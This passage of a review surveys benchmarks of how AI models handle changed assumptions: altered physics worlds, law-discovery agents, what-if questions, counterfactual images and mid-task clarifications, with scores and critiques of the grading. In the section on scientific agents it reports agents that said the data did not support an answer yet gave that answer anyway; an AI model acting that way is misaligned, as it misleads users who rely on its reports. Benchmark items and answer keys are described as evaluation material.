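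The ranking suits a missing price, which the model cannot guess. It would be too strict for an obvious slip, where the model can state an assumption and answer at once, and the user can easily correct the assumption. The ranking also depends on someone being there to reply. If the answer goes straight to other software, a question may never reach a person, and a flaw mentioned only in the text may go unread.

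## Physics worlds with a different law

In the beam problem, several models noticed that a gauge reading conflicted with mechanics, then kept the mechanics and ignored the reading. A tester can also reverse this by declaring the observations correct, so that the model has to give up the law. Physics suits such a test because one law supports many predictions, and the tester can calculate how each one changes.

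Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three such worlds. In one, force determines a body's speed instead of its acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy bodies fall faster than light ones and smoke rises by itself. In the third, every measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second. The law isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work it out from 10 or 12 observations given in everyday language.

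### Four stages and two scores

Each trial has four stages:

- **Induction:** the model proposes a set of rules that explains all the observations.
- **Formulation:** it rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
- **Prediction:** it applies the rewritten rules to five new situations.
- **Review:** it reads its own three replies and looks for errors.

Every stage runs in a new session, and only the text of the model's replies passes from one to the next. Zhang separated the stages to show where a model fails, and argues that this also prevents an early error from affecting later results. Separating them can't fully prevent that, because the model makes its predictions from its own rules, and if those are wrong, it can apply them perfectly and still get a wrong answer.

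During induction, the model may not use certain words from modern physics. In the world where force determines speed, the banned words include "acceleration", "inertia", "gravity", "energy" and the name of any physicist. The ban applies even to denials, so "there is no acceleration" fails but "the pace does not increase" is allowed. This makes it harder to recite a textbook theory, but a model can still bring in the idea under another name. Claude avoided "density" by writing "heavier per equal volume". A model also fails if it names a familiar law to set it aside, even though it may be reasoning well.

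The content score measures whether the rules fit the world. In the world where force determines speed, one of the score's six conditions is that a body stops as soon as the push ends, and a rule that lets bodies coast fails automatically. The structure score measures whether there are not too many rules, no two make the same claim, and each comes from the observations. A set of five or more rules must also include at least one cross-reference, such as "follows from Rule 2".

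These conditions measure how tidy an answer is more than whether it tracks which conclusions depend on which rules. A single phrase can satisfy the last condition, and the model never has to say which conclusions would fail if a rule were false. A causal graph, with arrows from each assumption to whatever depends on it, would come closer to testing dependence. The structure score also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.5 failed it in every trial of the first world until Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest possible set of rules. The results below come from runs with that paragraph.

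To pass a trial, a model must pass the content checks for induction and formulation and get all five predictions right. In the first two worlds it must also pass the structure check. The review has a separate score. Before each round, Zhang locked the prompts, criteria and expected answers in a file whose digital fingerprint would reveal any later edit. Nobody could therefore relax a criterion unnoticed after seeing the results, but the criteria could still have been wrong. Two AI judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, marked each reply separately. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the replies for a world, as they did in all three, a human settled the disagreements.

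### When force determines speed

In ordinary mechanics, force equals mass times acceleration, or *F* = *ma*. In this world *F* = *mv*, where *v* is speed, so a steady push gives a steady speed.

For a falling body, the force is its weight, which is proportional to its mass. If we write the weight as *mk*, with *k* the same for every body, then *mk* = *mv* and *v* = *k*. Everything falls at the constant speed *k*, and the distance fallen in time *t* is

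*s* = *kt*

In ordinary mechanics, without air resistance, the distance a stone falls from rest is *s* = ½*gt*², so doubling the time quadruples the distance. In this world, doubling the time only doubles the distance. If a stone falls 5 metres in the first second, after two seconds it has fallen 10 metres in this world and 20 metres in ordinary mechanics.

| Situation | Ordinary mechanics | When *F* = *mv* |
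|---|---|---|
| A stone falls for twice as long | four times the distance | twice the distance |
| A stone falls from a tower twice as tall | takes about 1.4 times as long | takes twice as long |
| The same push moves a block twice as heavy | takes about 1.4 times as long | takes twice as long |
| Someone throws a ball off a cliff | lands away from the cliff | lands directly below the point of release |
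| Heavy and light stones fall together | land together | land together |

The last row is an independent consequence.

The models passed 6 of 15 trials. Claude passed 3 of its 5, GPT-5.5 passed 2 and Gemini passed 1. Claude failed two trials at formulation, where it dropped or distorted a rule it had induced correctly. GPT-5.5 passed every content check in all five trials but failed three trials on structure alone. Without the structure score, the models would have passed 9 of 15.

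Gemini failed induction four times. Zhang describes all four failures as reversions to *F* = *ma*, but in three of those trials Gemini got all five predictions right, and *F* = *ma* would have given wrong answers. Its rules may instead have failed because they omitted a required condition or used a banned word.

Each trial included three predictions of a ratio, and all 45 were correct. These predictions are fairly easy because the model is told in the observations that twice the effort gives exactly twice the pace and that bodies fall at one unchanging pace. It mostly has to extend a proportion it was given.

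### Aristotle's physics

The total was again 6 of 15, but GPT-5.5 passed 4 of its 5 trials, Claude passed 2 and Gemini passed none. Every set of rules passed the structure check. Modern textbooks usually present Aristotle's mechanics as a mistake, so the models had to set aside a familiar correction, and they did not always manage it. In one trial, Claude wrote that a body "speeds up, slows down, or holds steady", although none of the observations describes a change of speed during a fall.

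Some of the expected answers go beyond the observations. One situation has a feather falling in a chamber with no air. According to the answer key, this can't happen, because Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible. In one trial, Claude predicted that the feather would fall straight down, and it failed. But none of the 12 observations mentions empty space. They include a pebble falling slowly through honey and quickly through air, so it is reasonable to infer that things also fall quickly where there is no air.

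The answer key also requires a stone twice as heavy to sink in about half the time, but the observations show only that a heavier ball lands sooner. A model trained on text about Aristotle has an advantage on such questions, so a pass is only partial evidence that the model reasoned from the observations.

### A world where everything fades

The ten observations of the third world include three measurements. A weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Sealed hot water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin, a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero, in 10 seconds. A spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. All three give the same rate:

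(3.7/10)^(1/100) ≈ (319/353)^(1/10) ≈ (60.5/100)^(1/50) ≈ 0.99

A quantity that starts at *x* falls to *x* × 0.99^*t* after *t* seconds. The observations rule out air and friction as causes, and the loss has no underlying mechanism.

In ordinary physics, a swing shrinks because it loses energy. The energy of a swinging spring is proportional to the square of the size of its swing. If the spring lost 1% of its energy each second, about 36.6% (0.99^100) would remain after 100 seconds. The swing would shrink only to the square root of that, about 60.5% of its original size, or about 6.1 cm, but the observed swing is 3.7 cm.

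Changing the rate doesn't make the energy explanation fit, even though a single rate fits all the measured quantities. Energy would have to fall by about 2% a second to match the spring, but by only 1% a second to match the water, because the water's heat energy is roughly proportional to its temperature in kelvin.

In each trial, the models had to give four new numbers. The last column of the table shows what the usual formulas would give if energy fell by 1% a second. These values are illustrative calculations, not the models' answers.

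| Prediction | Expected answer | If energy lost 1% a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum at 10°, after 30 seconds | 7.4° | 8.6° |
| Sealed tea at 400 kelvin, after 60 seconds | 219 kelvin | 219 kelvin |
| Flywheel at 200 radians per second, after 100 seconds | 73 | 121 |
| Marble orbiting at 1 metre, after 60 seconds | 0.55 metres | no clear answer |

The orbit has no clear answer because the zero point of orbital energy is a convention, so "1% of it" has no fixed size.

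No model passed a trial in this world. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Zhang reports that models that got the size wrong had typically stated the steady fading correctly but then calculated with a relation from standard physics. Most often they treated energy as the quantity that fades.

This looks like a patch because the model accepts that a swing shrinks without friction but still calculates as if the shrinking were a loss of energy. The invented answer about hyperbolic geometry had the same fault, since it gave the correct angle sum and then used Pythagoras's theorem. The clearest candidates for patching are two Claude trials and one GPT-5.5 trial in which the model passed induction and formulation but failed prediction.

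The perfect record on direction is only weak evidence that a model understands the law, because almost every observation describes something shrinking or slowing, and a model could simply answer "less" each time.

Some of the 23 errors may also have other causes. The count includes every answer of the wrong size, and Zhang doesn't report how many match the energy calculation. In 12 of the 15 trials, the model had already failed induction or formulation. The most common induction error, in 4 of 8 failures, was not recognising that one rate applies to everything. A model that gave each system its own rate could follow its rules and still get the wrong number.

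Zhang says that gravity otherwise works as usual, and under ordinary gravity the marble would speed up as its circular orbit shrank. But speed is also a measured quantity, so the marble's speed should fall by 1% a second. These requirements conflict, so the answer key's 0.55 metres is a doubtful standard for the 15 predictions about the orbit.

### How well the models and judges found errors

At the review stage, the models usually missed their earlier failures. Among trials with a content failure, they wrongly reported no error in 5 of 6 when force determined speed, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's world and 10 of 15 in the fading world.

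Some of these misses are understandable. The review prompt gives the model its own replies but not the observations or the pass conditions, so the model has little chance of noticing that a rule doesn't fit the world. The prompt also asks whether each prediction follows from the model's rules, and a model that applied a wrong rule consistently can truthfully say yes. The model also reported no error in the three fading-world trials where its rules were correct but its predictions failed. These trials are stronger evidence, because the model could check its predictions against its rules.

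The AI judges were unreliable too. In the first audited round for each world, the human reviewer sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disagreements in the world with Aristotle's physics, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the world where force determined speed. In 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts in the fading world, the GPT judge cited a banned word that wasn't in the reply or objected to a word that wasn't on the banned list. A text search would have avoided both mistakes.

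Both judges also belong to the same model families as two of the three models they marked, and might favour those models' answers. The human reviewer looked only at disagreements, so any mistake the judges shared would have remained.

Five trials per model are too few to show reliably which model is best. A model with a 50% chance of passing each trial would have about a 19% chance of passing at most one of the five, and the same chance of passing at least four. Zhang presents the results as patterns in these 45 trials rather than a ranking. The study also has no world with ordinary physics, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the banned words and strict marking. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes such a control, with one simulated room that follows ordinary physics and 14 others that each have one law changed.

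### Finding out by experiment that a law fails

Zhang's observations already contain the evidence against the familiar law, but in real research a scientist may have to look for it. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents, models that can carry out a series of actions, can find such evidence. They let agents run experiments in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, and tell them in the prompt that the laws may differ from ours, but not how. In one world the force switches between attraction and repulsion over time, and in another some of the particles that exert forces are invisible.

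The agent has up to 16 rounds. In each, it can release test particles and choose when to measure their positions. The measurements have a little random error added. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data. At the end, it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

The prediction score compares the program's output with the true paths of particles the agent hasn't seen. For the explanation score, another AI model marks the written account from 0 to 1, using a human-written guide. To pass a world, the agent needs a prediction error below 0.1, relative to how much the paths vary, and an explanation score of at least 0.9.

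The researchers ran 11 models five times in each world. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
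| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5's typical error was a fifth of Opus 4.7's, yet Opus passed more worlds. Their explanation scores, each with a standard error of 0.03, are too close to rank the models. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus on explanation. Its explanations barely improved after four rounds, while its prediction error kept falling. Opus kept improving on both scores and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanation at 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5 settling on a law early and then adjusting its constants instead of reconsidering the law.

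### Good predictions and good explanations

In one world, test particles respond to 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones. In the failed runs that the researchers analysed, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed invisible particles. Both kept assuming that everything exerting a force is visible and changed other parts of the law to compensate. Opus made the visible particles pull harder, while GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or gave the visible particles fixed paths.

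In one of these runs, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain. It attributed the difference to random error and unpredictable close encounters. Another world had three kinds of particles that exerted forces of different strengths, one of them repulsive. In two runs, Opus found evidence of these differences but discarded it as overfitting (mistaking random variation for a real pattern). In all ten failures in this world, the final law gave every particle the same strength.

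The choice of experiments also matters. In the world where the force changes direction over time, Opus in some runs measured over a long period, saw the particles' speeds oscillate and found the right law. In another run it made only short measurements, during which the force looked constant, so nothing it saw contradicted its first guess.

An agent can also find the right law and still predict badly. One world uses an ordinary inverse-square force, which falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. GPT-5.5 identified it in four of five runs, but its programs failed when a particle passed straight through the source, where the formula divides by zero. One program predicted a path far from the true one. Since this law is familiar, the failures reflect problems with programming rather than with giving up an old assumption.

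The explanation score can be misleading too. In one world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force and predicted the particles' paths almost perfectly. The judge gave it 0.5 because it had missed the "fractional" operator from which the researchers derived the force. But in two dimensions, one such operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of about 0.16, the value Qwen3.5 used. Qwen3.5 may therefore have lost marks for describing the right force in different terms.

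The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which is closely related to the model with the highest explanation score. Wiemann and colleagues point out that it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when agents had fewer rounds, which is some evidence against favouritism. Opus 4.7 also sorted its own failures and GPT-5.5's by cause. It attributed 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures to never considering the right kind of law, compared with 6 of its own 30. The largest group of its own failures (8 of the 30) came from experiments that couldn't distinguish between rival explanations.

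### Changing one formula

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) give the agent a narrower problem. They altered 12 known laws to make 108 new ones, then placed each new law in three settings, making 324 tasks. The agent chooses input values, sees the results and has to find the altered formula.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies is *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². An altered law could use *r*³ instead of *r*², so that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. It could also add the masses instead of multiplying them, so that doubling both masses doubles the force instead of quadrupling it. Wiemann and colleagues describe these changes as new parameters within a known family of laws, which slightly understates them, because replacing multiplication with addition changes the form of the equation.

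But each new law is a modified version of a known one, and, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes, the relevant variables are already known. The agent doesn't have to propose an invisible particle or discover that the results depend on when the experiment is run. The prompt supplies any other equations in the task, and they stay correct. The agent therefore has to replace one formula but doesn't have to rework everything that depended on it.

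GPT-5 was the strongest of the 11 models, finding the right formula in 75.9% of tasks. The table shows its percentage scores on the easiest and hardest tasks.

| Setting | Law with few alterations | Law with many alterations |
|---|---|---|
| The law alone | 90.3 | 87.5 |
| The law inside a complex system | 72.9 | 40.3 |

When GPT-5 could study the law alone, extra alterations hardly lowered its score. It struggled mainly when it also had to separate the law's effects from those of the surrounding system. Extra alterations lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, from 88.2% to 36.8% even when it could study the law alone. The heavily altered laws also tend to have more complicated formulas, so this fall needn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 kept relying on the familiar law.

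A tool for running programs helped weak models but slightly hurt most strong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng, Tam and colleagues suggest that strong models used the tool to refine a formula that already fitted fairly well, and so stopped looking for a better one. Their evidence is a correlation, but the pattern resembles the one in *DiscoverPhysics*, where GPT-5.5 committed to a law early.

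### Evidence that agents gather but don't use

Agents doing more ordinary scientific tasks also tend to keep their first idea. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying ions in a solution. In 68% of the records of agents' work, the agent gathered a result and didn't use it. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief, and in only 26% was a belief revised because a test had contradicted it.

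These percentages include cases that aren't mistakes. An agent that starts with the right idea has no reason to change it, and a routine simulation may not require a hypothesis. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine tasks (82%) than in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, also labelled the steps in the records.

Changing the evidence gives a clearer test, because the tester knows whether the answer should change. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks in three versions: with the evidence intact, with the evidence for the correct answer withdrawn, and with that evidence reversed. When the evidence was withdrawn, Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit, and agents often reported that the data didn't support the original answer but gave it anyway. When the evidence was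 reversed, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. These results come from a small number of tasks.

One remedy is to make the agent record what each belief depends on. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents keep an explicit causal model that links their hypotheses to predictions and experimental results, and revise it when a prediction fails. On *DiscoverPhysics*, these agents gave more accurate explanations and predictions than agents without such a model.

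## What-if questions with no single right answer

When the removed assumption is a fact of history or technology, the tester can't calculate what should follow, as they could after changing a law of physics. If the question is what the world would be like had smartphones never caught on, one good answer might describe a slower spread of the mobile internet, and another might describe the other pocket devices people would have bought. The tester therefore has to judge the explanation rather than the conclusion.

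Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, built WhatIfBench to test models on what-if questions with no single right answer, and released it in August 2026. They collected 611 questions from sites such as Quora, the *xkcd What If* series and an alternate history forum, and kept 220. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 mix the two. The models answer in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 marks every answer using a method called PRISM, which gives one mark for the chain of causes and effects and another for how well the answer covers the subject.

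### Turning an answer into a graph

GPT-5.4 first splits the answer into separate claims and draws arrows between the claims that the answer connects. The score uses only arrows for causes, conditions, results and consequences, and ignores those for contrast, background or order in time. GPT-5.4 then takes each causal arrow in turn and decides whether the answer explicitly makes that connection. It must reject an arrow if the connection needs outside knowledge, if the direction is unclear, or if the two claims merely appear near each other. The process score is

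process score = 100 × (causal arrows that the answer supports) / (all causal arrows)

Wang and colleagues publish one full example, "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?" In the answer, the pilots would have brought a modest military benefit and had a much larger effect on society. Women with combat experience would have been harder to push out of the armed forces after the war, so an arrow from combat experience to continued service would count. Female casualties would also have forced a debate about women's citizenship. Later in the answer, women might have gained access to military academies sooner, but an arrow from the casualties to the academies would fail because the answer never connects them. Both arrows are illustrations, since the study gives no process score for this answer.

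Each question has its own list of criteria. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

| Criterion | Mark | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| How the change could have come about | 3 | names no earlier event that would have led to it |
| How the armed forces would have taken the women in | 5 | says nothing about recruitment, rank or units |
| Effect on the war | 6 | gives no estimate of scale |
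| Effect on American society | 6 | says little about backlash or jobs after the war |
| Consistency and uncertainty | 5 | doesn't compare Soviet women pilots |

The marks add up to 25 out of 50, which gives a rubric score of 50. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores, so a process score of 70 would have given this answer a final score of 60.

None of the five faults is a patch, because the answer doesn't keep any conclusion that depends on women being barred from combat. It loses marks for missing detail, though the prompt asked only for a careful, direct answer. A low score on WhatIfBench can therefore mean that a model reworked the right things but wrote too little about them.

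### Results for six models

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

The same six models scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, an older set of what-if questions with fixed answers. Qwen3-Max ranked first on IfQA but fifth on WhatIfBench. However, the models' WhatIfBench ranking almost matches their ranking on a general index of AI ability (a correlation of 0.94), so WhatIfBench may mostly measure general ability.

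Every model had a higher process score on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 and 57.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that scientific mechanisms are more stable and so easier to reason about. How the models write may also matter, because a prompt designed for causal questions lowered GPT-5.5's science score to 64.0 and raised its history score to 68.3. Longer answers made almost no difference.

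Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. An answer shows premise drift if it departs from the what-if assumption, for example by slipping back to the real world. It has a causal gap if a causal link lacks support or a step between cause and effect is missing. It has a broken chain, which they call topology fragmentation, if its long line of consequences doesn't hold together. One answer can have several faults.

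| Share of each model's weak answers | Premise drift | Causal gap | Broken chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 70.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.8% | 59.9% | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.7% |

These rates cover only the weak answers, so the 14.5% rate at which GPT-5.5 drifts from the premise doesn't apply to all its answers. If a third of its answers were weak, for instance, the drift in them would amount to about 5% of the total. The rate of causal gaps is high partly because unsupported links, which count as causal gaps, also lower the process score and so help push an answer below 60.

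### How a coherent patch could score well

Premise drift is the fault most like a patch, and it can have no effect on the process score. For example, two invented answers to the smartphone question might each have three links.

| Link | Reorganised answer | Patched answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People kept basic phones, so they had no apps for hailing cars | People kept basic phones, so phones stayed cheap |
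| 2 | Without those apps, they went on ringing taxi firms | Because phones were cheap, more people hailed cars with an app |
| 3 | Taxi firms kept their customers, so taxi licences kept their value | Taxi firms lost customers to the apps, so taxi licences lost their value |
| **Process score** | **100** | **100** |

The patched answer relies on an app that a basic phone can't run. But it states every link clearly, and the process score checks only whether the answer states each link. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this score doesn't measure whether a link is true in the real world.

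The rubric is supposed to catch such errors, but its penalty is mild. GPT-5.4's instructions cap an answer with premise drift at an average of 6 out of 10 across the criteria. A patched answer with a perfect process score could therefore reach (100 + 60) / 2 = 80, well above GPT-5.5's average. That score would also be too high for the answer to count as weak, so the table of faults would omit it. Premise drift could therefore be more common among fluent, well-organised answers than the table suggests.

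The process score also doesn't account for consequences that an answer never mentions, and only the rubric gives credit for breadth. An answer with only two links, both stated clearly, gets a process score of 100, while one that traces twenty and states fifteen of them clearly gets 75.

Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic scores. The correlation between PRISM and the raters was 0.81 for the process score, 0.88 for the rubric and 0.83 for the final score, compared with 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94 between raters. The six models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge. This agreement shows that PRISM applies its rules much as people would, but people applying those rules would also give the patched answer full marks for its links.

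Human auditors accepted 89% to 92% of the arrows that GPT-5.4 drew. As judge, GPT-5.4 rejected 34% to 46% of the causal arrows in an average answer, depending on the model. It is instructed to reject arrows by default, so an ordinary reader would probably find some of the rejected links in the text.

### What should stay the same

Unlike WhatIfBench, *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, includes a separate list of things that should stay the same. The model is given a scenario of two or three sentences and asked to rewrite it as if one event had been different. Many rewrites can be right, but each has to keep what the change wouldn't affect and alter what it would. In one scenario, rain makes a field too wet, so Timmy's soccer practice is cancelled. If he had been due to play badminton instead, the rewrite should keep the rain but have practice go ahead indoors.

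A rewrite passes only if it meets all the criteria for its scenario. Across 2,377 scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. The most common error on these short texts was changing something that should have stayed the same. Patching, where a model keeps something that should have changed, was less common.

In another scenario, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. The model has to describe what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. The bone should still be broken, because changing the recommendation doesn't change the injury. In the expected rewrite, the hospital staff question his decision. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the scan so that the bone was intact. It worked backwards from the new recommendation to a likely reason for it. Some human writers would do the same, since surgeons don't normally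 send patients with a broken thigh bone to physiotherapy.

Raghavan and colleagues treat the change as an outside intervention that leaves all earlier events unchanged. The rubric for the combat pilots instead gives its highest marks to an answer that rewrites earlier American history to make the change believable. An answer that altered attitudes to women before the war would gain marks under this rubric but lose them on Raghavan and colleagues' test. A tester should therefore state in the prompt whether earlier events stay fixed.

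### Pictures of a world with a different law

A picture is easier to mark than a long explanation if the change has one clear visible result. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, used this idea in CF-World, a test for image generators released in June 2026. (The turkey in the title learns from daily feeding to expect food, and is wrong on Thanksgiving.) The test has almost 1,100 scenes based on school-level laws in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. Each scene has a prompt at three levels, as in this example based on one of theirs:

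| Level | What the prompt contains | Correct picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person in a swimming pool | The person is partly under water |
| 2 | The same scene with infinitely strong surface tension, so that the person stands on the water | The person stands on the water |
| 3 | The same scene with infinitely strong surface tension | The person stands on the water |

Levels 2 and 3 have the same law, scene and correct result, but only the level 2 prompt states the result. If a generator fails at level 2, it can't or won't draw the result even when the prompt describes it, so a failure at level 3 isn't evidence about its reasoning. If it succeeds at level 2 but fails at level 3, it can draw the result when instructed to but didn't work it out from the law.

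Two AI models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, separately score each picture from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the result that the changed law should produce. If a generator scores below 0.5 on the ordinary scene, its scores for levels 2 and 3 become zero. The table uses the scores from Qwen3-VL, which agreed more closely with human raters. The last column divides the level 3 score by the level 2 score.

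| Image generator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Share kept from level 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 88% |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 81% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 62% |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 68% |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 55% |

All six lost more points between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3. This suggests that drawing an unfamiliar result is a bigger obstacle than deriving it, but the scoring accounts for part of the first drop. Qwen3-VL, the judge, is told to mark level 1 in a balanced way but to search aggressively for flaws at levels 2 and 3. The rule that sets some scores to zero also affects only levels 2 and 3. The gap between those two levels is a fairer comparison because the judge marks both the same way.

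Video generators show a similar first drop, even when people grade the results. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, tested generators that produce video with sound. The best one, Seedance 2.0, passed the physics criteria on 66% of ordinary prompts but passed only 21% of prompts that explicitly asked for something impossible, such as thunder before the lightning flash.

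The gap between levels 2 and 3 may also arise because a prompt that states the result gives the generator more guidance. Cui and colleagues ran a similar check by removing the stated result from 195 prompts. Seedance 2.0's pass rates for the two versions were 62.6% and 59.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Extra guidance therefore seems to matter little under familiar laws, though the generator may be reproducing what normally happens. CF-World would need its own version of this check, with the result stated in half of the ordinary scenes.

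Some of CF-World's prompts also include wording that conflicts with the scene's new law. The published prompt for the pool scene describes a person "wading", or walking through water. A picture with the person's legs under the surface matches that word but breaks the new law, so a failure on this scene is weak evidence that the generator couldn't derive the result.

BAGEL-CoT is a version of BAGEL that writes out its reasoning before generating an image. Over five runs, its average score at level 3 was 0.285, compared with 0.172 for BAGEL. At level 2, where the prompt already states the consequence of the law, the score rose even more, from 0.295 to 0.435. The written reasoning therefore seems to have helped with unusual pictures in general, and the gain at level 3 may not come from working out the consequence.

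Lei and colleagues also gave ten open generators simple symbolic scenes with explicit rules, such as gravity that pulls to the left. Scores were low under both the ordinary rules (0.19 to 0.61) and the changed rules (0.07 to 0.53). No generator's score fell by more than 0.12 when the rule changed, and one generator's score did not fall at all. On these scenes, the generators' main difficulty was applying any stated rule, familiar or not.

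## An assumption withdrawn in the middle of a task

Most of the tests so far give the model the changed assumption before it starts work. In practice, people often correct an assumption after the model has written a draft or a program that depends on it. The model can then edit the old version or start again from the corrected request. A patch is often visible in the end because some parts of the work make sense only under the old assumption.

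The main study of this problem, *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meta. It describes a user who asks for help polishing a memo for the next day's review. The model assumes the review is a board meeting and writes in an upbeat executive style. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, which has to establish why a launch failed. The model adds the causes of the failure but still plays them down.

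The user never mentioned a board. The model guessed, and the correction withdraws its guess. Lin and colleagues call this failure early posterior collapse, a term that comes from probability theory. If *D* is the conversation so far, *z* a possible interpretation of the request and *c* the clarification, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(*z* | *D*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *z*, *D*) × *p*(*z* | *D*)

An ideal assistant would at first assign some probability to several interpretations, then lower the probability of the wrong ones to almost zero after the clarification. The researchers infer from the finished work that an old interpretation is still active, without measuring these probabilities inside the model.

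### A patched program and a rebuilt one

The difference is clear in code. In this invented example, a user asks for a program that records greenhouse temperatures and reports their average. The model assumes there is one thermometer, so it treats the data as a plain list of numbers. The user then explains that there are several thermometers and each reading comes with its thermometer's name.

| Part of the program | First version | Patched version | Rebuilt version |
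|---|---|---|---|
| Input | temperatures | names and temperatures, but it discards the names | names and temperatures |
| Storage | one column | one column | two columns |
| Request for an average | no name needed | accepts a name but ignores it | uses the name to select readings |
| Test | 10 and 20 average 15 | the same test | A's 10 and 20 average 15, even when B reads 30 |
| Rounding | one decimal place | one decimal place | one decimal place |

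Suppose thermometer A sends 10 and 20, and B sends 30. The rebuilt program reports 15 for A and 30 for B, while the patched one reports 20 for both. The patched program still passes its old test, which uses only one thermometer. Rounding doesn't depend on the withdrawn assumption, so the rebuilt program should keep it.

Converting new data to an old format isn't always a patch. If the user had only moved the same list of numbers from a text file to a spreadsheet, converting it on arrival would be good engineering. The conversion fails here because the old storage can't hold the names.

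### The same information in a different order

Lin and colleagues wrote 20 pilot tasks and 30 especially hard ones by hand, and generated another 290 that cover writing, planning and coding. Each task begins with an ambiguous request, which a later message clarifies. They ran 7,160 trials on two models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash.

To test whether an early guess does lasting harm, the researchers gave the models the same information in three ways. They counted an answer as successful if it satisfied the clarified request, and separately scored how well it met the explicit constraints.

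| Order | Pro: success | Pro: constraints met | Flash: success | Flash: constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 74.3% | 62.3% | 77.9% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 74.2% | 55.4% | 75.7% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 74.1% | 45.7% | 71.8% |

Pro's success fell by 11.4 percentage points between the first row and the last. It lost 4.2 of those points even when the clarification came first, so the order accounts for the other 7.2. Pro met the explicit constraints equally well in every order, which fits the idea of patching, where the answer follows the new details but doesn't suit the new purpose.

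Lin and colleagues accept that order could matter for other reasons, such as a tendency to give the latest message the most weight. That alone should help when the clarification comes last, which is when the models did worst. But a model might do better simply because the last thing it reads is the request it has to carry out. Under the researchers' explanation, traces of the old interpretation should also have risen steadily across the three orders for both models, but they didn't.

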